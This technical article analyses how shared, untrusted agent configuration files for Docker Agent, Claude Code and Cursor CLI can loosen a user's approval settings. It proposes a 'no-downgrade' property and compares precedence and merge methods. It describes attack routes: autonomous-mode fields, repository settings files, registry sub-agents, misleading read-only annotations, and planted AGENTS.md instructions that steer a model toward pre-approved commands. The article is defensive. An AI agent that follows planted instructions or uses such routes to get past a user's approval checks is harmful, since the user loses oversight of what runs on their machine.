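# How untrusted agent configurations can weaken a user's safety settings, and how precedence rules prevent it

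## What agent configurations contain and who writes them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as reading files, running shell commands and querying web services. The model only produces text. A separate program, the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions and asks the user for approval where its settings require it. Two such frameworks are Docker Agent, made by the container company Docker, and Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. An agent configuration is the file or package that sets an agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions and automatic commands.

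Developers share agent configuration files much as they share code, so the person who starts an agent may not have written its configuration, or even read it. The file can still influence which actions the agent runs on that person's machine without asking for approval. When the file conflicts with the user's own settings, the framework's precedence rules determine which one applies.

### From a proposed tool call to an action

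A session is a loop. The framework sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "tool `shell`, command `git status`". The framework runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then continues. Docker describes its own runtime as a loop of this kind that also includes sub-agents (agents to which the first one can delegate work).

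The framework makes one of three decisions before it runs a tool call. According to Docker's *Permissions*, "allow" runs the tool at once, "ask" requires the user to confirm first, and "deny" blocks the tool and returns an error to the agent. Claude Code has the same three decisions. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, while a deny rule for a pattern such as `rm` commands leaves the tool in place and blocks the matching calls. Claude Code's "ask" prompt for a shell command shows the exact command and a short description, and the user can approve it once, approve it and not be asked again for that kind of command, or refuse.

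Permission rules produce some of these decisions: each is an allow, ask or deny entry that matches particular tools or arguments. No list of rules covers everything, so a framework also needs an approval mode, the general rule for the calls that no specific rule covers. (Docker Agent's name for it is safety mode, Claude Code's is permission mode.) Docker Agent first labels the call. A read-only tool or a harmless command such as `ls` counts as safe, a command such as `rm -rf` counts as destructive, and the rest is unknown. The mode then maps the label to a decision:

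| Label of the call | In strict mode | In balanced mode | In restricted mode | In autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | ask | allow | allow | allow |
| destructive | ask | ask | deny | allow |
| unknown | ask | ask | deny | allow |

If nobody has picked a mode, an older default applies: read-only tools run and everything else asks.

The "safe" label may be unreliable when a tool comes from outside, because it depends on an annotation that marks the tool as read-only. Docker's *Agent Configuration* explains that custom tools and tools from MCP servers (programs or services that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) come with their own annotations. Whoever wrote the tool therefore influences whether balanced mode runs it without a prompt.

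### A configuration file, line by line

The following file is an invented example in the YAML format of Docker Agent. It defines a single agent that reviews code.

```yaml
version: 16
agents:
  root:
    model: anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-5   # the language model
    instruction: |                       # text that the model reads
      Review the code in this project.
      Never use sudo.
    add_prompt_files: [AGENTS.md]        # more text for the model
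    toolsets:                            # what the agent can do
      - type: filesystem
      - type: shell
    safety: balanced                     # approval mode
    hooks:                               # automatic commands
      session_start:
        - type: command
          command: "./scripts/setup-env.sh"
permissions:                             # permission rules
  allow: ["read_*", "shell:cmd=git status*"]
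  ask:   ["shell:cmd=git push*"]
  deny:  ["shell:cmd=sudo*"]
```

Suppose the user has no settings of their own. If the model proposes `git status`, the call matches an allow rule and runs. If it proposes `sudo apt update`, the deny rule blocks it. No rule matches `rm -rf build`, so the mode applies, and balanced mode asks the user first because the command is destructive. `ls` also matches no rule, but it runs without asking because it is safe. The `safety` line has this effect only because the user has not set a mode. In Docker Agent, a mode set by the user takes precedence over it.

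Unlike the entries above it, the `hooks` entry defines a hook, which is a command or built-in function that the framework runs automatically at a set point, here the start of the session. Docker's *Hooks* presents hooks as a way to get deterministic control alongside the model's behaviour. The setup script runs because it is in the author's file, without the model proposing it.

A real file can contain much more, including settings that tighten safety. An author can set `readonly: true` to remove all of the agent's tools that can make changes, or `redact_secrets: false` to turn off the default scrubbing of passwords and access keys from tool calls, tool output and messages to the model. Each setting is one line in the same section of the file.

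### Settings and instructions

The example forbids `sudo` with both a setting and an instruction. The deny rule is a setting, which the framework enforces whatever the model produces. The sentence "Never use sudo" is an instruction, which makes the model less likely to propose such a command but doesn't block the command if the model proposes it anyway. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where the program enforces permission rules, while prompts and the instruction file `CLAUDE.md` affect only what the model tries to do. A University of Maryland course page similarly sorts Claude Code's files into context files such as `CLAUDE.md`, policy files such as `settings.json`, and capability files, which add tools, commands and hooks.

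This protects the user when a stranger wrote the instructions, because a claim that the user has approved everything in advance does not change any permissions. Instructions can still do harm, though, because they influence which calls the model proposes, and some calls need no approval. If the user's rules already allow every `npm` command, a stranger's instructions can lead the model to propose any of them, and they will run without approval. The instructions may also come from someone other than the configuration's author. In the example, `add_prompt_files` makes Docker Agent look for `AGENTS.md` in the current directory and the directories above it, and load the closest match at every turn. If a user runs their own YAML file inside someone else's repository, the model receives the instructions in that repository's `AGENTS.md`.

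Enforcement also has limits. Claude Code matches shell rules against the text of a command, so a rule against commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push when an option comes before the word `push`. Docker warns that permissions help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary for untrusted agents, and it points users to its sandbox for stronger isolation. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch, which the operating system enforces, and when it must ask for permission.

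### How a configuration reaches the user's machine

| Route | What the user does | Who chose the content |
|---|---|---|
| Named local file | runs `docker agent run agent.yaml` | whoever wrote that file |
| File in the current directory | runs `docker agent run` with no file name | whoever put `docker-agent.yaml` there |
| Settings folder of a repository | starts Claude Code in a folder with `.claude/settings.json` | whoever can commit to the repository |
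| URL | gives Docker Agent a web address | whoever controls that address |
| OCI registry | runs `docker agent run myorg/agent:tag` | whoever can publish under that name |
| Sub-agent reference | runs a configuration that names another one | whoever publishes the other one |

The routes differ mostly in how much the user has to do. A user who names a file chooses it deliberately. But according to Docker's documentation, `docker agent run` without an argument uses `docker-agent.yaml`, `docker-agent.yml` or `docker-agent.hcl` from the current directory if one is there, and a built-in agent otherwise. Running the command in a freshly cloned repository can therefore start a stranger's agent without the user choosing it.

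Claude Code reads a repository's settings folder in the same way, so that teams can share settings. Anthropic recommends committing `.claude/settings.json` so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins, although some of these entries take effect only after the user trusts the folder, and a few never apply from such a file. Developers shared project settings this way before agents existed. Microsoft's code editor VS Code keeps them in a `.vscode` folder, which Microsoft says makes them easy to share through version control.

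An OCI registry stores container images and similar packages. Docker's *Agent Distribution* describes how to run an agent directly from a registry, without a separate download step where the user might open the file. If a user registers `coder` as an alias for `myorg/coder`, the command `docker agent run coder` does not show that the configuration comes from a registry.

Sub-agents are the route a careful reader is most likely to miss. One line in a configuration can name an agent in a registry, which Docker Agent pulls automatically, according to Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems*. If the line names a changeable tag, Docker Agent looks up the tag's current content at every run. Handing a task to the sub-agent never needs confirmation. The user may have read the whole configuration but seen only the sub-agent's name. However, the sub-agent's session inherits the approval mode of the session that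 called it, so the sub-agent's author cannot choose a different one.

### Three owners

Each setting has an owner, the party whose wishes it reflects. The user owns personal files, aliases and command-line flags. The author is whoever wrote a configuration that someone else runs, such as the owner of a cloned repository, and owns its contents. In a company, the organisation is a third owner and can deploy managed settings that its users' own files cannot override.

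Docker lists four places where a file can declare Docker Agent's approval mode, and explicitly assigns two to the user and two to the agent author. In Claude Code, a file's location generally shows whose settings it contains. The file `~/.claude/settings.json` in the home directory belongs to the user and applies to every project. Inside a project, `.claude/settings.json` is the shared file, and `.claude/settings.local.json` holds the user's private exceptions.

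A configuration file's location usually indicates who owns it, but not always. A repository's owner can commit a file called `settings.local.json`, so Claude Code exempts that file's allow rules from the trust step only while the version-control system git does not track it. Users can also write rules for other people. When users of the VS Code extension permanently approve a command, they can save the rule in the project's shared file, and once they commit that file, the rule is part of their colleagues' configuration too. The `author` field in a Docker Agent configuration doesn't prove who wrote the file, because the writer fills it in. The user's own files are also not always present. A Claude Code cloud session on a single repository reads the committed settings, because they are part of the clone, but not the personal files on the user's machine.

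### Malicious, careless and compromised authors

A malicious author writes the configuration to carry out actions on other people's machines. A careless author means no harm. For example, a developer working in a disposable container might set `safety: autonomous` to avoid the prompts, then publish the file without thinking about that setting. Docker Agent accepts this value from authors, and Docker warns that a new session then runs every tool call without prompting if the user has set no mode. A compromised author is honest, but someone else has taken over their account or computer and can change a previously safe configuration under a name that people trust.

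Different defences work against different authors. Docker Agent lets publishers sign a configuration, and a user who checks the signature will notice if an intruder with access to the registry, but not to the signing key, has replaced the file. A signature doesn't help against malicious or careless authors, because they can sign their own configurations. Docker says a valid signature proves only that a key holder published the file with certain claims attached, not that the claims are true. A publisher's reputation helps users avoid malicious authors, but it does little to protect them when an intruder takes over a trusted configuration.

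The line `safety: autonomous` reads the same and has the same effect whoever wrote it. A framework therefore can't determine why the line was written, but it can take into account where the line came from and whether it makes an action easier to run than the user wanted.

### When the more specific file should not win

Many programs resolve conflicts between files by using the more specific one, so a value set for one project overrides a value set for all projects. Claude Code follows this rule for ordinary settings, including the choice of model. Anthropic illustrates it with the one-line tips that appear while the model works. If a user has turned the tips off everywhere but a team's project file turns them on, they appear in that project. The user can turn them off again in the project's local file.

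This is sensible for tips, editor themes and model names. The people who run a project know things about it that a user's general file cannot reflect, and a bad value does little harm, because the user sees the wrong colour or model and changes it back.

Neither reason applies to an approval mode set by a stranger. Suppose a user has chosen strict mode for all projects, then clones an unfamiliar repository containing a file that sets the mode to autonomous. If the more specific file took precedence, the user's strict setting would stop applying in the very repository where it was needed. The repository's owner may well know more about the project, but the approval mode should reflect what the user is willing to risk on their own machine. The error is also hard to notice because its only symptom is a missing prompt, and by then the command has already run.

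Frameworks have reason to respect some of the safety settings that authors write. A team has good reasons to let its members run the project's tests without a prompt, and a project file that forbids deployment to production protects everyone who clones it. VS Code generally lets a project's settings override the user's, but according to Microsoft's *User and workspace settings*, they cannot override application-wide settings on updates and security. Docker Agent uses the author's approval mode only if the user has not set one.

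## A definition of weakening, tested on the ways of combining settings

When a user runs a stranger's agent configuration, the framework has to combine the user's settings with the stranger's to make one decision for each tool call. Checking whether a method of combining them weakens the user's protection requires an exact definition of "weaken".

The meaning starts from an order. Deny is the least permissive decision, allow is the most permissive, and ask lies between them:

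deny < ask < allow

Ask belongs in the middle because the call can still run, but only if the user agrees. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for a program that checks every call agents make to a company's data systems. Its middle decision is "defer", which means the program holds the call until someone outside the agent decides, and refuses it if no decision arrives.

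### The no-downgrade property

Write U for the user's settings and A for an author's configuration. A method of combining them has the no-downgrade property if, for every author configuration A and every tool call c:

decision(U and A together, c) ≤ decision(U alone, c)

The author's file may leave a decision as it was or make it stricter, but it may never make one more permissive.

The definition covers "every author configuration" because users don't know in advance whose file they will run, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst file anyone could write. One bad file is therefore enough to refute the property. The definition also covers "every tool call", so stricter settings on some calls can't make up for weaker settings on others. A configuration that adds prompts to a hundred harmless commands but removes the prompt from `git push` is still a downgrade.

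"U alone" includes the framework's built-in default. In Docker Agent, a user who has set nothing gets the older default, which runs read-only tools and asks about everything else. The property compares against whatever the user would have had without the author's file, so if the user already allows everything, no configuration can be a downgrade.

The definition also takes the description of the call as given. No method of combining decisions can correct a false read-only label on a tool that the author supplies. The definition doesn't cover hooks, because they run without the model proposing a call.

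In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) define the reverse of this property. They call a way of combining policies monotonic if adding another policy can never turn a granted request into a refused one. In their example of a failure, a policy lets everyone open a log, and adding a rule that refuses doctors turns a doctor's request from granted to refused. They were interested in how easily people can reason about a policy as it grows, and they used monotonicity to describe languages, without claiming that every language should have it. When the added policy comes from an untrusted source, the dangerous change is from refused to granted, and a change like the doctor's is harmless.

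### Four methods of combining settings

Author-first precedence uses the author's value if there is one, otherwise the user's, and otherwise the default. User-first precedence swaps the author and the user. A union of rule lists pools everyone's permission rules and checks them in a fixed order: deny, then allow, then ask. Tighten-only merge computes the author's and the user's decisions separately and takes the stricter one, which is the minimum in the order above.

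The table applies all four to a single call, in a framework whose default is to ask. Bold marks a downgrade.

| User's setting | Author's setting | User alone | Author-first | User-first | Union, deny first | Tighten-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny | allow | deny | **allow** | deny | deny | deny |
| ask | allow | ask | **allow** | ask | **allow** | ask |
| none | allow | ask | **allow** | **allow** | **allow** | ask |
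| allow | ask | allow | ask | allow | allow | ask |
| allow | deny | allow | deny | allow | deny | deny |

Author-first precedence fails whenever the author's setting is more permissive than the user's, as when a user chooses strict mode and then clones a repository that sets autonomous mode.

User-first precedence does much better. If the user has set a value, that value applies regardless of the author's file. The rule fails only when the user has set nothing, because the author's value then replaces the default. Docker Agent chooses its approval mode this way, through a seven-step precedence chain that puts every user-owned source ahead of the author's. If the user has set no mode, an author's `safety: autonomous` therefore takes effect, and `rm -rf build` runs without the approval prompt that the default would have triggered. Docker advises users to review other people's configurations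 or set a mode themselves.

Even an author who seems cautious can cause a small downgrade here. Docker's description of the default, taken literally, means that a shell command such as `ls` needs confirmation, because the shell is not a read-only tool. Balanced and restricted modes both run `ls` without asking. So for a user who has set nothing, strict is the only one of the four modes an author can declare without loosening anything. This conclusion comes from the documentation, not from testing the program.

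The union preserves the user's deny rules whatever the author adds, because deny comes first, but it can weaken the user's ask rules. If the user's file has an ask rule for `git push` and the author's file has an allow rule for it, the framework reaches the allow rule first and pushes without a prompt. Docker Agent merges its permission rules in this order.

Checking ask rules before allow rules would fix that case, but a union could still weaken the user's settings. Suppose the user has no rule about `git push` and relies on strict mode to ask about everything. The author's allow rule is then the only one that matches, and it approves the call before the mode is applied. A union therefore guarantees protection only against calls the user has denied by name.

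*Tether* (2026), a paper on a policy engine for monitoring agents, includes a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean 4, that adding permissive rules to a policy cannot override a rule that denies. The union has only this part of the property. The paper also proves a stronger result for policies marked as required. If a required policy denies an action, the combined policy denies it too, whatever the local rules, the default or any other granted policy would decide. A required policy thus sets an upper limit on permissiveness, and a user's settings must do the same to prevent an author from loosening them.

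### Why the minimum works, and two ways to get it wrong

Tighten-only merge has the no-downgrade property because it takes the minimum of the user's and the author's decisions, so the result is never more permissive than the user's own, whatever the author's file contains. If the author's file gives no decision on a call, the framework treats that as allow, which leaves the user's decision unchanged.

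An implementation can still lose the guarantee, for example by applying the built-in default too late. Suppose the framework takes the stricter of the user's and the author's values, and uses the default only when neither has set one. A user who has set nothing then gets the author's value, as in the third row of the table, because there is no other value to compare it with. The framework has to fill in the default as the user's value before making the comparison.

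Merging the settings piece by piece, instead of merging the finished decisions, is also a mistake. Suppose a user is in strict mode with no rules, and an author's file sets strict mode and allows every shell command. The merged mode is still strict, but if the framework pools the rule lists separately, the author's allow rule approves the shell command before strict mode has any effect. The framework can avoid this by working out each side's decision in full and then taking the minimum. The user's settings give ask and the author's give allow, so the result is ask.

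Of the published designs for agents, the one by Millstone and colleagues is closest to this method. Whoever is responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, and whoever builds an agent can add an agent policy. Every call starts as denied. Only the owner's rules can make it eligible to run, and either policy can then tighten the result to defer or deny. They prove, for their formal model, that an agent policy cannot widen what the owner granted and that the order in which rules match does not affect the result. If the user takes the owner's role and the configuration's author takes the agent builder's, this design is tighten-only merge with a default of deny.

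The experiments in the same paper give weaker support for the merge. Across 3,621 trials with four models and simulated Jira and ServiceNow systems, the rate at which protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison. But Millstone and colleagues compared agents with and without their whole enforcement program, which also filters records and masks text, so the drop can't be credited to the merge. They also exclude malicious policy authors from their threat model, so the argument for using the minimum against a hostile configuration rests on the proof.

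*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) extends the idea beyond single decisions. When two policies combine, the result keeps only the tools that both permit, the smaller of the two budgets, and every human-approval requirement from either. One of the paper's theorems is that combining policies can never add a tool or remove an approval requirement. Each kind of setting has its own definition of "stricter", which a real configuration file would need.

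### Docker Agent's modes have no single strictest value

A mode is harder to rank than a single decision because it contains three decisions, one each for safe, destructive and unknown calls. In that order, strict mode is (ask, ask, ask) and restricted mode is (allow, deny, deny).

One mode is at least as strict as another if it is at least as strict for every label. Autonomous mode is the most permissive of the four because it allows everything. Balanced is the next most permissive, since it allows only safe calls and asks about the rest. Strict and restricted are both stricter than balanced, but neither is at least as strict as the other. Strict mode asks before running a safe call such as `ls`, which restricted mode runs without asking. But restricted mode refuses `rm -rf build`, which strict mode would let the user approve.

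The modes differ because they serve different situations. Strict mode is meant for sessions with someone at the keyboard. Docker describes restricted mode as a profile for unattended runs, where nobody could answer a prompt, so its fallback never shows one.

For five of the six possible pairs of different modes, tighten-only merge simply gives the stricter mode of the pair. The exception is strict with restricted:

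| | Safe call | Destructive call | Unknown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| tighten-only merge | ask | deny | deny |

The result is none of the four modes. A framework can't implement "use the stricter mode" by ranking the modes from one to four and picking the lower number, because any such ranking produces a downgrade. If strict has the lowest number, a user who chose restricted and runs a configuration that declares strict ends up in strict mode, where `rm -rf build` needs only a confirmation instead of being refused. If restricted has the lowest number, a user who chose strict and runs a configuration that declares restricted ends up in restricted mode, where `ls` runs without the prompt the user wanted.

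Rounding to a nearby mode doesn't help either, because none of the four is as strict as (ask, deny, deny) for every label. Docker Agent's `safety` fields accept only the four names and reject anything else when the file loads, so the merged result could not be written into a configuration. A framework with these modes would have to keep both the user's mode and the author's and compare their decisions on each call, or add a fifth mode. The fifth mode would ask even about safe calls, so if an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal, an unattended run could do nothing without an explicit allow rule.

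### What the user gives up

User-first precedence discards the author's stricter settings along with the looser ones. Suppose an agent works on a production database, and its author declares strict mode because even reading from the database can expose customer records. If the user has set balanced for all agents in their personal file, Docker Agent uses balanced, and a query tool marked as read-only runs without a prompt. The author can still forbid particular calls, because a deny rule holds whichever side wrote it, but the author's strict mode no longer applies. Docker advises users to "pin your own floor" by setting a mode. "Floor" suggests a minimum that stricter values can exceed, but the user's mode replaces the author's whether the author's is stricter or looser.

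Tighten-only merge applies an author's restrictions, but an author's allow rules never loosen a user's settings, even when they would be helpful. For example, a team cannot use the shared file to let its members run the project's tests without a prompt. Each member has to add the rule to their own settings or explicitly accept the team's.

It also lets an author obstruct the user. In Docker Agent's pattern syntax, a deny rule for `*` matches every tool and makes the agent useless. This does little damage, because blocked calls return errors and the user will soon stop using the configuration. Selective obstruction is worse. An author could deny only the command that runs a security scanner, or require confirmation for every file the agent reads. A user who has confirmed forty harmless reads may well confirm the next one without looking at it. All these configurations satisfy the no-downgrade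 property, because it concerns the framework's decisions and not the user's attention.

Even well-intended restrictions can measurably reduce how many tasks agents complete. In the trials by Millstone and colleagues, the share of tasks that agents completed, safely or not, fell from 79.1% to 60.9% once the enforcement program was in place. The share completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). Whether the program was a net gain depends on how much the unsafe completions were worth.

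Tighten-only merge seems the better choice for a stranger's configuration. If the configuration obstructs the user's work, the user usually sees an error or an extra prompt and can drop the configuration, whereas a missing prompt gives no warning. The case for tighten-only merge is weaker inside a team, where people know who wrote the configuration and shared allow rules save time.

### XACML: the combining method as an explicit choice

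Designers of access-control systems met the same problem long before AI agents. The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is a standard language for rules about who may access what. Several departments may write policies that apply to the same request, so the standards body OASIS defines a set of combining algorithms in the specification, and each policy names the one it uses. A policy can permit a request, deny it or not apply to it. (It can also fail with an error, which the table below leaves out.)

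The right-hand column shows the test results for five of the algorithms when a stranger adds a policy to a user's own. "Not applicable" counts as a refusal, as it does in Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's work.

| Algorithm | Result | Can the stranger turn a refusal into a permit? |
|---|---|---|
| permit-overrides | permit if anyone permits | yes, even against the user's deny |
| deny-unless-permit | permit if anyone permits, otherwise deny | yes, even against the user's deny |
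| first-applicable | the first policy that applies decides | yes, if the stranger's comes first or the user's does not apply |
| deny-overrides | deny if anyone denies, otherwise permit if anyone permits | yes, if the user's does not apply |
| permit-unless-deny | deny if anyone denies, otherwise permit | no |

Two of the names are misleading here. Deny-unless-permit sounds strict, but a single permit from anyone is enough to allow a request. Permit-unless-deny, despite its lax-sounding name, is the only one of the five algorithms with the no-downgrade property, because it takes the minimum and counts silence as permission. But it also allows any request that no policy mentions, so a user who has written nothing has no protection for a stranger to remove. The no-downgrade property therefore protects users little without a cautious default.

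XACML's first-applicable algorithm is a precedence chain, and its deny-overrides algorithm behaves like the union of rule lists, with the same gap where the user has set no rule. XACML has no counterpart to "ask"; the nearest is an obligation, which Tschantz and Krishnamurthi describe as an action the enforcing system must perform before it grants access or when it refuses.

XACML lets policy authors choose the algorithm that combines rules, which would be a weakness in an agent framework if untrusted files could make that choice. An untrusted file's author could choose permit-overrides for the combined policy, and the file's permit rules would then override any conflicting deny rules set by the user. The framework must either fix the method of combining settings or let the user choose it.

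### CSS: when the user's rule beats the author's

A more familiar version of the conflict occurs in web browsers. Cascading Style Sheets (CSS) is the language that sets the fonts, colours and spacing of web pages. A page's author supplies a style sheet, the reader may have one too, and the browser has its own defaults. *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Level 3* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, ranks these three sources.

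For ordinary rules, the author comes first, then the user, then the browser. This author-first precedence makes sense because most readers want a page to look as its designer intended. But anyone can mark a rule `!important`, and among marked rules the order is reversed, so the user's rule beats the author's. MDN's *Introduction to the CSS cascade*, a guide for web developers, gives the same ranking. W3C says `!important` is meant to create a balance of power between authors and users, and that it improves accessibility for people who need large type or particular colour combinations.

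In the standard's worked example, the user's style sheet indents paragraphs by 1em (a unit based on the font size) and the author's indents them by 1.5em. Both rules are marked important, and the browser uses the user's 1em. The user also asks for 18-point type but doesn't mark this important. The author marks a 12-point size as important, so the text appears at 12 points.

The `!important` mark protects users only because the cascade ranks users' marked rules above authors' marked rules. Authors can use the mark too, so if marked rules followed the ordinary order, any author could override the rules a user needs most by marking everything.

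CSS could not use tighten-only merge, because a 1em indent is neither stricter nor looser than a 1.5em indent. Such settings can only be combined by ranking their sources. Approval decisions can be ordered by strictness, so a framework can either rank the sources or take the stricter decision. Docker Agent ranks the sources for its approval mode. It gives any mode the user has set the same precedence that CSS gives to user rules marked `!important`, but the user doesn't have to mark it.

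## Which source decides the approval mode

Docker Agent chooses the approval mode of a new session with a precedence chain, an ordered list of sources in which the first one that sets a value decides. Docker lists seven steps:

| Step | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the `--safety` flag, for example `--safety strict` | user |
| 2 | the `--yolo` flag, an older way to choose autonomous mode | user |
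| 3 | the alias through which the user runs the agent | user |
| 4 | the `settings` block in the user's personal file | user |
| 5 | the selected agent's own `safety` field | author |
| 6 | `runtime.safety`, which covers the whole configuration | author |
| 7 | the built-in default: read-only tools run, everything else asks | Docker |

The user's four sources run from most specific to most general. A flag covers one run, an alias covers one agent, and the personal file covers every agent. A user can set strict mode in the personal file, give a familiar agent balanced mode through its alias, and still start that agent with `--safety strict` for delicate work. The more specific setting can safely win here because all four sources belong to the same person.

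Anyone reviewing a configuration has to check both `runtime.safety` and the selected agent's own field, because the agent's field takes precedence. A file with `runtime.safety: strict` near the top still starts in autonomous mode if the selected agent's field sets that mode. A configuration can also contain several agents with different modes, so choosing another agent with the `--agent` flag may change the mode.

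This user-first order is an exception within Docker Agent. Docker's *User Settings* describes the personal file as a low-priority source of defaults, which anything more specific overrides. Under that rule, a configuration's `safety` field would override the user's saved mode. Docker therefore gives the approval mode its own order of precedence and states that a configuration loaded from a file, a URL or an OCI registry can never override the user's saved `safety` value, alias option or flag.

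### Three users run the same file

Suppose a stranger publishes a configuration whose only safety setting is `runtime.safety: autonomous`. Three people run it, and in each session the model proposes `rm -rf build`.

The first user has saved `safety: strict` in the personal file and passes no flags. Steps 1 to 3 supply no value, and step 4 supplies strict mode. Docker Agent stops there without checking the author's value, and it asks the user before running the command.

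The second user has just installed Docker Agent and changed nothing. Steps 1 to 5 supply no approval mode, so step 6 sets it, and the command runs without a prompt. The built-in default would have required a prompt, but it applies only at step 7.

The third user normally works in autonomous mode and has saved the older setting for it, `YOLO: true`. Wary of an unfamiliar agent, this user passes `--yolo=false`, which is the second source in the chain. According to Docker, an explicit `--yolo=false` only suppresses a saved `YOLO: true` or an alias's `yolo` option for that run, while other settings and the defaults in the agent's file still apply. With the saved value suppressed, no higher source overrides the `autonomous` default in the agent's file, so the command runs in autonomous mode despite the flag.

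| User | Author's file sets no mode | Author's file sets autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| saved `safety: strict` | strict | strict |
| nothing saved | built-in default | **autonomous** |
| saved `YOLO: true`, passes `--yolo=false` | built-in default | **autonomous** |
| saved `YOLO: true`, passes `--safety strict` | strict | strict |

The third row shows why the mistake is easy to make. `--yolo=false` brings the prompts back, as the user expects, when an agent declares no mode. It doesn't help when the agent's author has declared a permissive mode, which is when the user most needs it. `--safety strict` works in both cases because it chooses a mode, whereas `--yolo=false` only removes one.

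Under a literal reading of Docker's documentation, a saved `safety: autonomous` also stays in force when the user passes `--yolo=false`, even though `YOLO: true` is just an older spelling of the same choice. These results come from the documentation, and the program might behave differently.

### Telling "off" apart from "not set"

A precedence chain works only if the framework can detect whether a source has set a value. An on/off option can be on, off or not set. If the framework stores "off" and "not set" the same way, it can't distinguish a user who turned the option off from one who never set it.

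In Docker Agent, a user who has saved `hide_tool_results: true` can't show tool results for one run by passing `--hide-tool-results=false`, because the program doesn't track whether the user typed that flag. It does track whether the user typed `--safety` or `--yolo`, because otherwise a saved setting would keep autonomous mode on after the user had explicitly refused it.

False is already the default for `YOLO`, and Docker does not specify whether saving `YOLO: false` counts as a preference. If it doesn't, a user who added the line as protection is in the same position as the second user above. Users can avoid this uncertainty by naming a mode with `safety`, which overrides `YOLO` if a file contains both. A misspelt mode stops the file from loading, so a typing error isn't treated as having no preference.

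Programs can also start Docker Agent sessions through its API. According to Docker, if the program sends no `safety_policy` value, the session takes the author's default when its first run starts, because Docker Agent doesn't load the configuration until then. If the server restarts before that run, the session keeps the built-in default instead. The same request can therefore produce a session that runs everything or one that requires approval for most actions, depending on when the server restarts. Docker's description of this case mentions only the author's two fields, not the user's saved settings, so a program that creates sessions should always send a `safety_policy` value.

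### When the user has expressed no preference

The second user's result is intended behaviour, because Docker knowingly accepts `autonomous` from authors.

An agent's author may have good reasons to choose the approval mode, but an empty settings file doesn't mean the user has agreed to that choice. The author knows what the agent is for, and an agent built to work alone in a disposable container is of little use if it stops at every step. Users who care can also set a mode themselves. But every field in the `settings` block is optional, and Docker tells users that they rarely need to edit the file by hand. Many of the people with no saved mode will be new users who don't know that modes exist. Others will be experienced users on a new machine or in a fresh container, where their personal file is missing.

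The remedy available today is for the user to pin a value:

```yaml
# ~/.config/cagent/config.yaml
settings:
  safety: strict
```

This closes the gap for new sessions that the user starts with `docker agent run` on that machine (resumed sessions keep the mode they already had). However, none of the four modes matches the built-in default, so someone who likes the default and only wants to stop strangers from changing it must accept either more prompts, with strict mode, or slightly fewer, with balanced mode. Docker could fix this by letting users save the default as a named mode, but pinning would still help only people who had heard of the problem.

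A safe built-in default would protect everyone else. Docker Agent has a fairly safe one, but it comes last in the chain, after the author's fields, so they can override it. Moving the default ahead of them would prevent this, but the chain would then always stop at the default, and the author's fields would never have any effect, even when they were stricter. To keep an author's restrictions, Docker Agent would need a tighten-only merge at this point, using the default in place of the user's value.

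Docker could also accept `strict`, `balanced` and `restricted` in an agent's file but refuse `autonomous`. Authors could still weaken a user's setting slightly, so that `ls` runs without a prompt, but they could no longer set a mode that lets `rm -rf build` run without one. People who write agents for disposable containers would have to rely on their users to type `--safety autonomous` themselves. Some users would paste that flag from the author's instructions without thinking, but the choice would be visible in the command they ran, while now it can be in a file they never open.

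Refusing `autonomous` seems the best of these remedies to adopt first, because it removes the worst outcome with only a small change to the program and no action from the user. A tighten-only merge would be more thorough, but it requires a different way of combining settings.

### Claude Code ranks the repository's file above the user's

Claude Code has a general order for all its settings, and Anthropic gives it as five levels, highest first:

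1. managed settings, which the organisation deploys
2. settings that the user passes on the command line with `--settings`
3. the project's local file, `.claude/settings.local.json`
4. the project's shared file, `.claude/settings.json`
5. the user's personal file, `~/.claude/settings.json`

The user normally owns levels 2, 3 and 5, and the repository's author owns level 4. The user's two higher sources usually don't help when they first start Claude Code in a freshly cloned repository. The local file usually doesn't exist yet, and if the clone does contain one, somebody else wrote it. The user also has no reason to override the settings on the command line, because they don't yet know that the repository's settings conflict with their own. That leaves only the personal file, which ranks last, whereas Docker Agent ranks the equivalent file above anything the author can write.

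Command-line settings also give only partial protection. A key that the user passes with `--settings` overrides the same key in the project's files, but every key the user leaves out keeps its value from those files. If the user sets only the approval mode this way, the repository's other settings still apply. The separate `--permission-mode` flag likewise sets only the mode, and only for one session.

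Because the general order gives the repository priority, Anthropic has to make exceptions for safety settings, such as barring the permission modes `auto` and `bypassPermissions` from project files. Such exceptions can work well, but the framework's developers must remember to add one for each dangerous setting. If they forget one for a new setting, a repository can change that setting. Forgetting does less harm under a user-first order, because a team's shared value only fails to reach a member who has saved a different one, and that person will probably notice and ask why.

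A precedence order that suits settings such as the model works poorly for the approval mode, and both Docker and Anthropic treat that mode as a special case. Docker gave it a separate precedence order, while Anthropic kept one order for all settings and restricted the approval mode's values.

### CVE-2025-61592: a project file that overrode global settings

A vulnerability in Cursor CLI, the command-line program of the AI code editor Cursor, shows what can happen without an effective exception. MITRE's *Cursor CLI* (2025), an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reports that the program automatically loaded a project's configuration file, `.cursor/cli.json`, from the directory where the user was working. That file could override certain global settings, so a repository's author could cross the trust boundary between the repository's content and the user's own configuration.

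| | |
|---|---|
| Finder | Assaf Levkovich, JFrog Security Research |
| CVE number reserved | 26 September 2025 |
| CVE entry published | 3 October 2025 |
| Finder's advisory published | 4 November 2025 |
| Severity | 8.8 out of 10, "high" (CVSS 3.1) |
| Affected versions | Cursor 1.7 and below |
| Fix | patch 2025.09.17-25b418f |

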